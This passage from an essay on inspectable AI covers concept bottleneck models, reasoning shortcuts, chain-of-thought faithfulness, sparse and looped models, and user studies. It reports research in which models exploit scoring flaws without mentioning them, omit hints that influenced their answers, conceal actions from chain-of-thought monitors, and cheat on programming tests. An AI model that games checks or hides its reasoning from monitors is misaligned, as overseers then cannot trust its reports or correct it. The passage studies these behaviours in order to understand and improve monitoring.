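This is good evidence that the named concepts matter in the hybrid, but it doesn't establish that they determine its answers. Many small weights on unnamed neurons can add up to more than five large ones. The accuracy figures also imply that the hybrid was right about at least a quarter of the birds that the leak-free model got wrong, and the unnamed neurons probably made the difference in many of those cases. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model's explanations are just as partial when the list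 of concepts is incomplete. They may indeed leave out what makes a bird a cuckoo, but they don't seem to me partial as explanations of the model's answer, which follows entirely from the values shown.

*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, October 2026), a reply co-authored by Espinosa Zarlenga, proves that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting the two conditions and its squared error can still rise by any amount when a user corrects a concept. This happens because the predictor learns to use the named and unnamed values together. A correction changes the named value but not the unnamed one, which can produce a combination that did not occur in training. This violates what Guide Labs calls validity.

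The researchers then looked at what happens when a user corrects only some of the concepts, as most users would. They trained hybrids on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 helped slightly. But 91.2% of the orders passed through a point where the model did worse on average than with no corrections at all. Verghese and colleagues added a loss that penalises any single correction that raises the error:

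max(0, error after the correction − error before it)

The new penalty cut the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%. The harm was usually small. The worst rise in loss averaged 0.0054 before the penalty and 0.0004 after it. An overseer who corrects three concepts out of 50 will rarely do much damage, but she can't assume that each accurate correction brings the model closer to the right answer.

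### Swapping 0 and 1

Reasoning shortcuts affect systems that learn their symbols from final answers alone. A shortcut can replace a concept's meaning entirely, whereas leakage adds to it.

Suppose a network looks at two pictures, each of a handwritten 0 or 1, and gives each picture a symbol. A fixed rule then answers "different" if the symbols differ and "same" if they match. The training data contains only the pictures and the right answers. Here is what happens if the network calls every 0 a 1 and every 1 a 0:

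| Pictures | Right answer | Swapped symbols | Answer from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Same | 1, 1 | Same |
| 0 and 1 | Different | 1, 0 | Different |
| 1 and 0 | Different | 0, 1 | Different |
| 1 and 1 | Same | 0, 0 | Same |

The network gets every answer right even though every symbol is wrong. More data can't fix this, because the table already covers every case. Editing the symbols doesn't expose the problem, because the answer still changes as the rule requires. For example, if an engineer changes the first symbol in the second row from 1 to 0, the answer becomes "same".

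*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows how to count such solutions by going through every possible assignment of symbols and keeping those that give the right answer for every combination in the training data. A network that reads one picture at a time has four possible assignments here. It can use the intended symbols, swap them, call everything 0 or call everything 1. Training rules out the last two because they always give the answer "same", which leaves the intended and swapped assignments. A network that reads both pictures together has 256 possible assignments. Sixteen of them always give the right answer, and only one of those 16 is the intended assignment.

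The shortcut survives because the rule is symmetrical, a point that *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) develops in general terms. Small changes to the task can break the symmetry. Marconato and colleagues used three digits and asked whether the number of 1s was odd. They trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system until each had produced 30 accurate models, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. When they made the systems read each digit separately, no model learned one. If the same network reads all three digits, swapping 0s and 1s turns an odd count into an even one, so the answers are wrong. With four digits, the swap leaves the answer unchanged. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), models trained on a four-digit version had a concept accuracy of 50%, which suggests that they were as likely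 to learn the swapped symbols as the intended ones.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes a car with the rule that it must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. If its network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car will still stop every time, but the reason shown for stopping at a pedestrian will be a red light that isn't there. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may drive at people.

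Proving that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true would not guarantee that it stops for pedestrians, because the symbol may be false when a pedestrian is in the road.

### What removes a shortcut

In the two-digit task, one picture labelled as a 0 in the training data is enough to rule out the swapped network, which gets that label wrong. Only the intended assignment then fits all the data. According to the benchmark suite, labels for either the 0s or the 1s would also be enough in its four-digit task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) extends the idea to adding digits from 1 to 9. A total of 10 has nine possible explanations, from 1 + 9 to 9 + 1, and one labelled picture of each digit is enough to identify the one that matches the images.

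A second task can also rule out the swap without labels. If the network must also support a rule that multiplies the two digits, the swap fails because two pictures of 1 should give 1, but the swapped symbols give 0. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a small set of digit pairs and scored concepts by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed and false detections. Concept scores were about 0 in all three systems after training on sums alone, between 38 and 78 after training on products alone, and at least 98 after training on both.

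On a harder task, where the training data contained only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, no remedy, including labels for some of the concepts, worked reliably on its own. Combining labels with a penalty that spreads predictions across all the digits raised the concept score to 88 in one system and 99 in another, but only to 42 in the third.

On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, a system trained only on the correct actions scored 71.4 for its actions and 39.4 for its concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2. Some of the remaining errors came from the labels, since annotators had often marked the concepts needed for a left turn as absent when they were present.

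A language model that writes a planning file has learned words such as "on" and "clear" from human writing, so it is unlikely to swap them systematically. Its mistakes are mostly translation errors.

### Causes that the written reasons omit

Written reasoning can be accurate but leave out what decided the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right option was always A, then asked a new question. The models chose A more often and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. One question was whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" is a plausible sentence about sport. Normally the model took "eighteen" to mean football's 18-yard box. When the pattern favoured "implausible", it wrote that "eighteen" probably meant a yard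 line in American football. Such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 points.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. To be sure the hint had mattered, they counted only the cases where the model switched to the answer it suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

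These models failed Barez and colleagues' requirement that a chain of thought leave out nothing critical. But following a hint takes hardly any intermediate reasoning, so a model doesn't need to write it down. The results therefore provide little evidence about long calculations, where the argument from necessity is strongest. They are more relevant to an overseer looking for bias or flattery, which also take no intermediate reasoning.

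Harry Mayne and colleagues' *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It tests whether a model's explanations help someone predict what the model will do next. A second model sees a question and the first model's answer, then guesses how the first model will answer a related question, both with and without the first model's explanation. Across 18 leading models, the explanations produced between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement in these guesses. They also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, so they seem to contain something an outside observer would miss. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were seriously misleading.

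The two kinds of result are compatible. A doctor's stated reasons may predict most of her later decisions and still omit that a drug company paid for her lunch. Mayne and colleagues measured how useful explanations are on ordinary questions, while Turpin and Chen tested whether explanations mentioned a cause they had planted.

Newer models may need new tests. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported a large increase in the tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though it found the model's chain of thought still legible and informative.

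### Trying to correct missed emergencies

If an internal representation is the reason for a wrong decision, changing it should correct the decision. In March 2026, Basu, Patel and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability without actionability* with 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent action. They used Steerling-8B, which has named concepts built in, and Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary language model. By their count, Steerling-8B caught 51 of the hazards and Qwen caught 65.

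They then tried to make the models catch the rest. In Steerling-8B, they set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard to chosen values. In Qwen, they amplified features from a sparse autoencoder. They also took the average difference between Qwen's hidden states for hazards it had caught and hazards it had missed, and added it to Qwen's hidden state at one of two late layers. The table shows each method at its best setting. The Steerling-8B figures cover only the cases a physician wrote for the study.

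| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference added at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference added at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Choosing the relevant concepts in Steerling-8B worked no better than choosing concepts at random. The best setting for the hazard concepts was zero, so switching them off did more good than switching them on. The effects of the post-hoc methods ranged from none to a modest gain. A push towards "urgent" could also produce false alarms, which neither column includes.

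Basu and colleagues think the models contained information about hazards that they didn't use. A probe trained on Qwen's hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98, but Qwen caught only 45% of the hazards. The researchers call this a 53-point gap between knowledge and action.

That figure is too large. AUC measures how well a probe ranks cases, while the 45% depends on the model's threshold for flagging a hazard, so the difference between them means little. The researchers also counted a hazard as caught only if the answer contained certain keywords. With a better list, Qwen's rate rose to 73%, so it had probably caught about half of the hazards it was counted as missing. The probe could also use the source of each case as a clue, because physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real patient messages. A probe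 that recognised only which set a case came from would reach an AUC of about 0.83.

The autoencoder result is weak evidence against autoencoders in general. Basu and colleagues trained theirs on about 63,000 tokens, and it used an average of 1,455 features per token, which is far from sparse. Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas experiment shows that editing features can change a model's output when researchers have found the right ones.

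The Steerling-8B result is more interesting, because the model's design guarantees that editing a concept changes the next token's score by a known amount. However, the guarantee covers one token at a time, and a judgement that a patient is in danger emerges over a long answer. That judgement need not correspond to any single concept in the list, and the discovered concepts and the residual can also contribute to it. This probably explains the result better than Basu and colleagues' suggestion that the concepts contribute almost nothing. They base that on 99.92% of the activations being below 0.01, but that leaves about 27 active concepts, close to the maximum of 32 that Guide Labs describes, so the figure mostly reflects the design.

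### Testing the other end

Most inspectable designs secure the last step, from the reason to the decision, but not the meaning of what enters it.

An overseer can test that meaning by changing one thing in the world and checking how the reason responds. If she photographs the same robin on a different branch, "red breast" should keep its value. If she shows the digit network a 0, the symbol should be 0. If a pedestrian steps into an empty road with no traffic lights, "pedestrian" should become true and "red light" should stay false. Each test needs someone who knows the concept's correct value, and designers hope to avoid that labeling work when they train on final answers or let another model supply the labels.

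## What inspectable structure costs in capability

The bank with the scorecard may misjudge some applicants whom the neural network would have judged correctly. People argue most about this loss of accuracy, but inspectable structure has other drawbacks that an accuracy score doesn't measure. A BDI robot may do every job in its plan library perfectly but be unable to do anything else. Someone also has to write those plans, or label 112 features in thousands of bird photographs. A model uses more computing time if it has to write out steps it could have taken internally, or if it needs more training to reach the same skill. Finally, a developer may reject an efficient new design because it would let the model do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

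Designers can often reduce one of these disadvantages by accepting more of another. For example, a bank whose scorecard is slightly less accurate than a neural network might match it by paying experts to find better factors.

### Why a simple model may be just as good

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model must be less accurate. Her argument builds on a point that the statistician Leo Breiman made in 2001: very different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The Rashomon set contains every model that does nearly as well as the best one:

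Rashomon set = {f in F : error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ}

F is the collection of models being considered, and θ is the extra error people will accept. If the best loan model gets 20% of its predictions wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set includes every model in F that gets at most 21% wrong. Rudin argues that when the set is large, it probably contains a model simple enough to read.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) worked out when this holds in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*. In one version, a fraction p of all the models belongs to the Rashomon set, and m simple models lie scattered among the rest as if at random. The chance that at least one simple model is in the set is then about

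1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If one model in a thousand is good enough, the chance that at least one of 3,000 simple models is good enough is 95%. That chance falls to 0.3% if only one model in a million is good enough.

In practice, simple models are not a random sample. For example, if missed payments matter only for applicants with short credit histories, no scorecard that adds up separate points for each factor can represent this. Another version of the proof therefore requires every complex model to have a simple one close to it, which is more realistic but hard to check for a real dataset. Semenova and colleagues suggest training several very different kinds of model as a practical test. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

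Noise in the outcome tends to enlarge the set of models that predict about equally well. For example, whether someone repays a loan depends partly on whether she loses her job next year, which a lender can't learn from her application. This uncertainty limits the accuracy of every model, and simple models soon get close to that limit, so a complicated model can improve on them only slightly.

### Evidence from tables of named factors

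Data in lending, medicine and criminal justice is often of this kind, stored in tables whose columns already mean something. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) predicted which pneumonia patients would die. Their model adds up one curve for each factor, such as age, and a small grid for each of a few pairs of factors, so doctors can inspect every part. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest, which combines hundreds of decision trees.

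The readable model also exposed a dangerous mistake. The model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, because the hospitals in the data had sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients who needed care. Doctors could see the asthma term and remove it. The random forest might have learned the same pattern, but it had no single term to inspect.

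In Rudin's best-known example, a program searched for the best short list of rules for predicting rearrest within two years. The list it found predicts rearrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It is about as accurate as the proprietary COMPAS score, but both are wrong about one time in three. The comparison therefore mostly shows how little a complicated model can add when the outcome is so hard to predict.

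I think these results make it unreasonable to use an opaque model on such data without first trying a readable one. They don't settle the question for other kinds of data, and Rudin limits her strongest claim to structured data with meaningful features. Individual pixels aren't meaningful in this way, and any simple rule about the brightness of particular pixels would fail as soon as the husky moved to the other side of the photograph. Image labels are also much less noisy, since people nearly always agree on whether a picture shows a dog, so a complex network can gain more accuracy before noise limits it.

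In 2019 Rudin and colleagues built an image network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. They tested the design on six standard networks, and its accuracy ranged from 2.9 points above the ordinary version to 3.5 points below. Any loss of accuracy was small, but the network compares hidden states, so a birdwatcher can see that it matched two wings but not whether it matched their colour or their shape.

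Language and open-ended action are harder still. No table of factors covers everything a person might ask a chatbot, and an agent's early choices change the situations it meets later. The Rashomon argument is only that a simple model may exist, given a fixed collection of models and a fixed measure of error. Rudin acknowledges that even when one exists, finding it can take a great deal of computation. Formal planning is a partial exception, because a readable problem file and a symbolic solver often beat a language model alone.

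### How the gap changes with the list of concepts

Concept bottleneck models give the most direct measurements for images, since researchers can train an ordinary network on the same pictures for comparison. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Das and colleagues extended the comparison to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using concepts suggested by a language model. The table shows two of their results alongside the bird results of Espinosa Zarlenga and of Koh and colleagues.

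| Task | Concepts | Accuracy with concepts only | Accuracy of the less restricted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, without leakage | 22 | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Birds, parts trained separately | 112 | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Ten classes of object or animal | About 130 | 86.4% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet | About 4,500 | 72.0% | 76.1% |

The baseline in the first row is a hybrid with 500 unnamed neurons, and the baselines in the other rows are ordinary networks. The studies also used different networks, so the rows show only a rough pattern, in which the gap is large with 22 concepts and falls to a few points with longer lists.

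A model's accuracy depends more on what its concepts cover than on how many it has. Koh and colleagues' model needed only ten concepts to match an ordinary network on knee X-rays, because radiologists already grade arthritis by those features. The concepts listed for Almudévar and colleagues' object pictures covered too little, and a model confined to them was right only a quarter of the time.

A long list of concepts can also close the accuracy gap when the concepts are meaningless. Suppose a designer replaces the 2,048 numbers in a network's last hidden state with 2,048 "concept" scores, each a random weighted sum of those numbers. The scores almost certainly preserve all the information in the hidden state, so a predictor that takes weighted sums of them can undo the mixing and match the original network exactly. Srivastava, Yan and Weng made this point in *VLG-CBM* (2024) and proposed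 comparing models with each class limited to a few concepts, such as five.

A small accuracy gap with thousands of concepts is weak evidence that a model can be made readable with little loss of accuracy. The gap could be small either because the concept names describe the images well or because the list is long enough to preserve the information in the original hidden state.

### Removing almost every connection

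A concept layer makes one stage of a network readable and leaves the rest opaque. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues describe OpenAI's weight-sparse models, which are designed to make the whole computation easier to follow. This can reduce capability much more than adding a concept layer does.

The researchers trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the others to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models.

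They then measured how hard each model was to understand, using 20 simple tasks such as closing a string with the right quotation mark. For each task, another program removed as many parts of the network as it could while keeping performance at a fixed level. It replaced each removed part with its average value, so it could no longer respond to the input. Fewer remaining connections meant less for a researcher to trace by hand.

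Sparse models used circuits about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Making a model of a given size sparser shrank its circuits further but made it worse at predicting code. Increasing model size improved this trade-off, so a larger sparse model could be both more capable and easier to trace than a smaller one.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because current chips are built to multiply full grids of numbers and gain little when most entries are zero. The researchers also had trouble keeping circuits simple beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, while leading models have many billions. By comparison, the concept module in Steerling-8B takes up about 4% of the model's parameters and showed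 no sign of a penalty that grew with scale.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with extra layers that translate between their hidden states. A change to a readable part of the sparse model can then carry over to the ordinary model. This avoids rebuilding the ordinary model, but that model is still not inspectable by construction, because it computes its outputs without the sparse one.

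### GPT-6 Astra does more without writing

Most leading language models sacrifice almost no capability to produce readable reasoning, because writing out steps makes them better at hard tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, raises the possibility that this reasoning will become less readable as models improve.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests. Scores rose from 83.0% to 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and from 22.4% to 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific computing. But a broad index of several tests rose only from 60.9 to 61.2.

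OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can judge the model's behaviour from its chain of thought. It connects this with Astra's ability to do much more than before without writing anything down, and with its greater control over what it writes.

The UK AI Security Institute measured the first change with competition mathematics. It made the models answer immediately, and estimated how long a person would take to solve problems that each model had a 50% chance of getting right. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute warned that Astra's training data may have included some of the problems, which would inflate its figure.

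*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside analysis, reached a similar answer using 37 tests of puzzles, coding, science and other subjects. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 55% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract patterns, while GPT-5.5 solved 1%. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, which made its limit hard to locate. A curve fitted to its short-answer results put the task length at which it succeeds half the time at 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary tests with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail them all, and got about 19 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3.0 minutes for GPT-5.5. The figure for Astra depends heavily on the imaginary tests, but the increase over GPT-5.5 is clear from the raw scores.

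This raises the difficulty at which a model has to write out its reasoning, though it doesn't refute the argument that some tasks are hard enough to require it. Models often no longer need a chain of thought for a problem that takes a skilled person 20 minutes.

To measure how well the models could control their reasoning, OpenAI told them to write it in a particular form, such as alternating capital and small letters. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. A model with this much control could also leave out whatever would alert a monitor. When OpenAI told Astra to conceal what it was doing, monitors that read only its reasoning missed far more than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

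The decline also appeared when nobody asked the models to conceal anything. OpenAI ran the tests from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability*, in which a second model reads the first model's reasoning and answers a question about what it did. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because its chains of thought were shorter and more often empty. The gap mostly closed when the chains were longer, although on a few tests Astra still gave reasons that left out what had influenced it.

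Astra could hide a short thought by not writing it, but OpenAI found that it could not disguise a long calculation as something else. While the models did a programming job, OpenAI asked them to secretly solve an unrelated, difficult mathematics problem that Astra needed at least 1,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions detected every attempt.

### Is the loss a price of capability?

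OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the content of the model's chains of thought during training, and quite confident that changes to the architecture did not cause the increase. Control rose during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, along with the model's ability to work without writing out its reasoning.

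In *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published a few days after the system card, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives three reasons why the company can rely less on reading chains of thought:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself alone.
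- Models have become better at thinking about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining, the first stage of training on large amounts of text, has made models much smarter without any written reasoning.

If the third reason is right, improving a model would make its reasoning somewhat less readable. A developer who wanted the model to write out its reasoning on every 20-minute problem would have to give up its ability to solve such problems silently, and some speed as well. But a correlation in one family of models doesn't show that better models must be less readable, and Pachocki hopes that changes to training will restore some of the readability OpenAI lost.

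OpenAI released Astra anyway because, in its tests, the model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety limits. The company says it will not accept a further decline beyond some threshold, which it has not specified, without new ways to show that a model is aligned.

### Using the same layers again

Shortly before the release, the news site The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also known as looping. In an ordinary Transformer, a hidden state passes through each layer once before the model chooses a token. A looped model sends it through some of the layers several times first. If a model has L_fixed layers that it uses once and L_loop layers that it uses T times, its effective depth is

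effective depth = L_fixed + T × L_loop

A 40-layer model that runs its whole stack twice has an effective depth of 80 layers. The ordinary 40-layer model had to write down intermediate results at least four times to follow a program for 200 steps. Running the stack twice would cut that minimum to two, and running it five times would remove the need to write anything down.

Looping saves memory because the model stores 40 layers of weights instead of 80. Each pass still takes computation, so looping saves computing power only if a looped model can match a larger one with less computation. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found looped models can match ordinary ones with 50–90% less computing power. If such savings hold for leading models, a developer who avoids looping to keep reasoning readable gives up large cost savings.

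OpenAI has disclosed little about Astra's design. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes Pachocki's most specific statement, that the depth of OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". That depth limits how much serial computation Astra can do for each token without writing it out, but the statement doesn't specify how many layers loop or how often. Pachocki also promised more details.

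A factor of two may matter more than it sounds. The same post cites a rough estimate, from experiments with open-weight models, that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of problem a model can solve without writing. Doubling the depth would then multiply that length by

2^(ln 2 / ln 1.3) ≈ 6

which is not far below the jump from 3.6 to 30.9 minutes. This is not evidence that looping caused the jump. The estimate comes from ordinary layers, and looping the same layers probably helps less. Nor has OpenAI said how Astra's depth compares with that of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the calculation does show that "within a factor of two" leaves room for a large change in what goes unwritten.

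In the system card, OpenAI denies that architecture was responsible for Astra's increased control over its chain of thought, but does not extend that denial to Astra's increased ability to work without one.

Critics worry most about later models. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the post quotes, points out that Pachocki's statement is consistent with a model that has a "dial" for the number of loops. The dial could be set low now, and a company could turn it up later under pressure from competitors. An ordinary model has no such setting, because adding layers requires more training. It isn't clear that using more loops would be worthwhile. One experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters could use 64 loops, but the largest looped model the post describes, with 20 billion parameters, uses two.

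### Turning up the loops in a small model

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) tested such an adjustable setting directly in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. They used Ouro, a family of small open models that normally loop four times, and ran each of two versions with four, six and eight loops.

In most of their tests, the researchers included the right answer in the question as the user's guess. They then checked whether the model admitted relying on it. A model sometimes finds the answer by itself, so they first estimated how often the hint made the difference:

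R = (accuracy with the hint − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the hint

If the hint raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, then R is 0.5, and at least half of the correct answers must be due to the hint. A monitor that reads the reasoning should therefore attribute at least half of the correct answers to the hint. If it attributes only 40% of them to the hint, the monitorability score is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. The score can't go above 100%.

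The number of loops mattered on three of the eight tasks, when the researchers told the model to hide the hint's influence. These are the scores for the version with 1.4 billion parameters:

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

On the other five tasks, the scores for reading the chain of thought were fairly stable. Accuracy also stayed about the same on most tasks, so the lower scores were not simply a result of the model getting worse. The extra loops therefore used more computing power and made the reasoning harder to monitor without noticeably improving the model. Ouro's designers chose four loops, and a model trained to use eight might gain more from them and might also write differently.

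Wang and colleagues found no evidence that looped models were generally harder to monitor than ordinary ones of similar size or depth. This comparison is less controlled, because the models also differed in their training. Together, the results suggest that the amount of unwritten computation matters more than whether it comes from new layers or repeated ones. But all the models were far smaller than Astra and could not attempt the long tasks where overseers most need to read the reasoning.

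### Paying to keep the reasoning readable

A developer can gain some readability by using more computing time. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model, given more time to reason, could match a larger one that reasoned briefly and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computing power in total. This works only if the smaller model can match the larger one by writing out more reasoning.

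Another option is to train for readability. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its chain of thought reveals which answer it is about to give. For each question, the model writes several chains and answers. A program then calculates how likely each answer would be after its own chain and after each of the others. Leaving out an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward is

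log [ probability after its own chain / average probability after all the chains ]

Suppose the model writes four chains, and the answer "B" has a probability of 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.3, and 0.9 is three times that, so the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If "B" had a probability of 0.9 after all four, the reward would be zero, because reading the chain would not help predict the answer.

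The method concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises the model for changing which answers follow a given chain, and this discourages it from developing a private code. Training uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy or evade a particular one.

Anwar and colleagues first made the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, harder to read by rewarding it for shorter chains. On a set of difficult science questions, its readability score from a language-model judge fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Their training then recovered 56.3% of the lost readability and kept 80.2% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 23.6% and kept 72.5%. Task performance stayed the same or improved on the two other question sets they checked, including the mathematics, so the main drawback was longer text.

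They also tried the method on a smaller model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and leave this out of its reasoning. The table shows the effect of the training with and without the penalty for changing which answers follow a chain:

| | Before | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Programs that really worked | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
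| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| False alarms | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

With the penalty, the model became easier to monitor and much better at programming. Readability did not reduce capability in this case, probably because the model had been cheating on problems it could solve honestly. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

The training also did not make it meaningfully harder for GPT-OSS-120B to control its chain of thought, once the researchers adjusted for length. The training can therefore restore reasons that a model has stopped writing down, but it does not yet help when a model can control what it leaves out.

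## Whether inspectable reasons help people and monitors catch errors

A readable reason is useful to an overseer if it helps her reject a system's wrong decisions without rejecting its right ones. Her overall accuracy is a poor measure of this, because someone who accepts every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time, without catching any of its errors. In 2021, a series of experiments on apartment prices showed that people can understand a model well and still miss its mistakes.

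### A clear equation and an overpriced flat

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model multiplied a flat's features by fixed weights and added the results. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the features and the model's predicted price. The researchers also varied whether the model used two features or eight.

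Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at predicting its price estimates. But they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them, and people who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The researchers suspected that information overload was the cause.

To see how this could happen, suppose a model adds $300,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, so it prices a 500-square-foot flat with three bathrooms at $1.4 million. Someone who sees only the features and the price may wonder who would pay that much for such a small flat with so many bathrooms. Someone who also sees the weights can check the sum and find it correct. The explanation is faithful, but checking the arithmetic doesn't remind them that a third bathroom adds little to such a small flat.

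### Two kinds of sparrow

A concept bottleneck model gives people something easier to check. If it reports that a bird has a striped chest, they can look at the bird. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two studies with 705 participants to test whether this helps. Participants classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent in one study, and photographs of birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows in the other. Each model used six yes-or-no concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

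The researchers gave participants one of four kinds of support:

- no help
- the model's answer
- the answer and the concepts the model had detected
- the same information, with the option of switching concepts on or off to see how the answer changed

Everyone classified ten items and received no feedback. For participants with a model, eight of its ten answers were right and two were wrong.

With the emails, all three kinds of help raised accuracy, from 76% to 81% with the answer alone and 83% with either version of the concepts. The three groups that received help did not differ significantly overall, but the concepts mattered more for emails the model got wrong. Participants who saw only the model's answer classified 55% of those emails correctly, while those who also saw the concepts, but could not change them, classified 68% correctly. There were only two possible answers, so classifying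 these emails correctly meant rejecting the model's answer. Seeing the concepts therefore helped people catch its errors.

The bird results are more mixed:

| Support | All birds | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Answer only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |
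| The same, only people who edited a concept | 86% | 91% | 65% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the two columns before them, given that the model got eight in ten birds right. Because of rounding, they could be off by four or five points.

People shown either version of the concepts did better than people with no help, but mainly because they accepted more of the model's right answers. On the birds the model got wrong, people without a model seem to have done best, probably because they had no wrong answer to mislead them. The differences between the four groups on those birds were not statistically significant, and each participant saw only two such birds.

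The comparison between the groups that saw the model's answers is more relevant to an overseer reviewing such answers. Overall accuracy was 83% when people could edit the concepts and 79% when they couldn't, but Bogani and colleagues found that this difference wasn't significant either.

### Leaving wrong concepts alone

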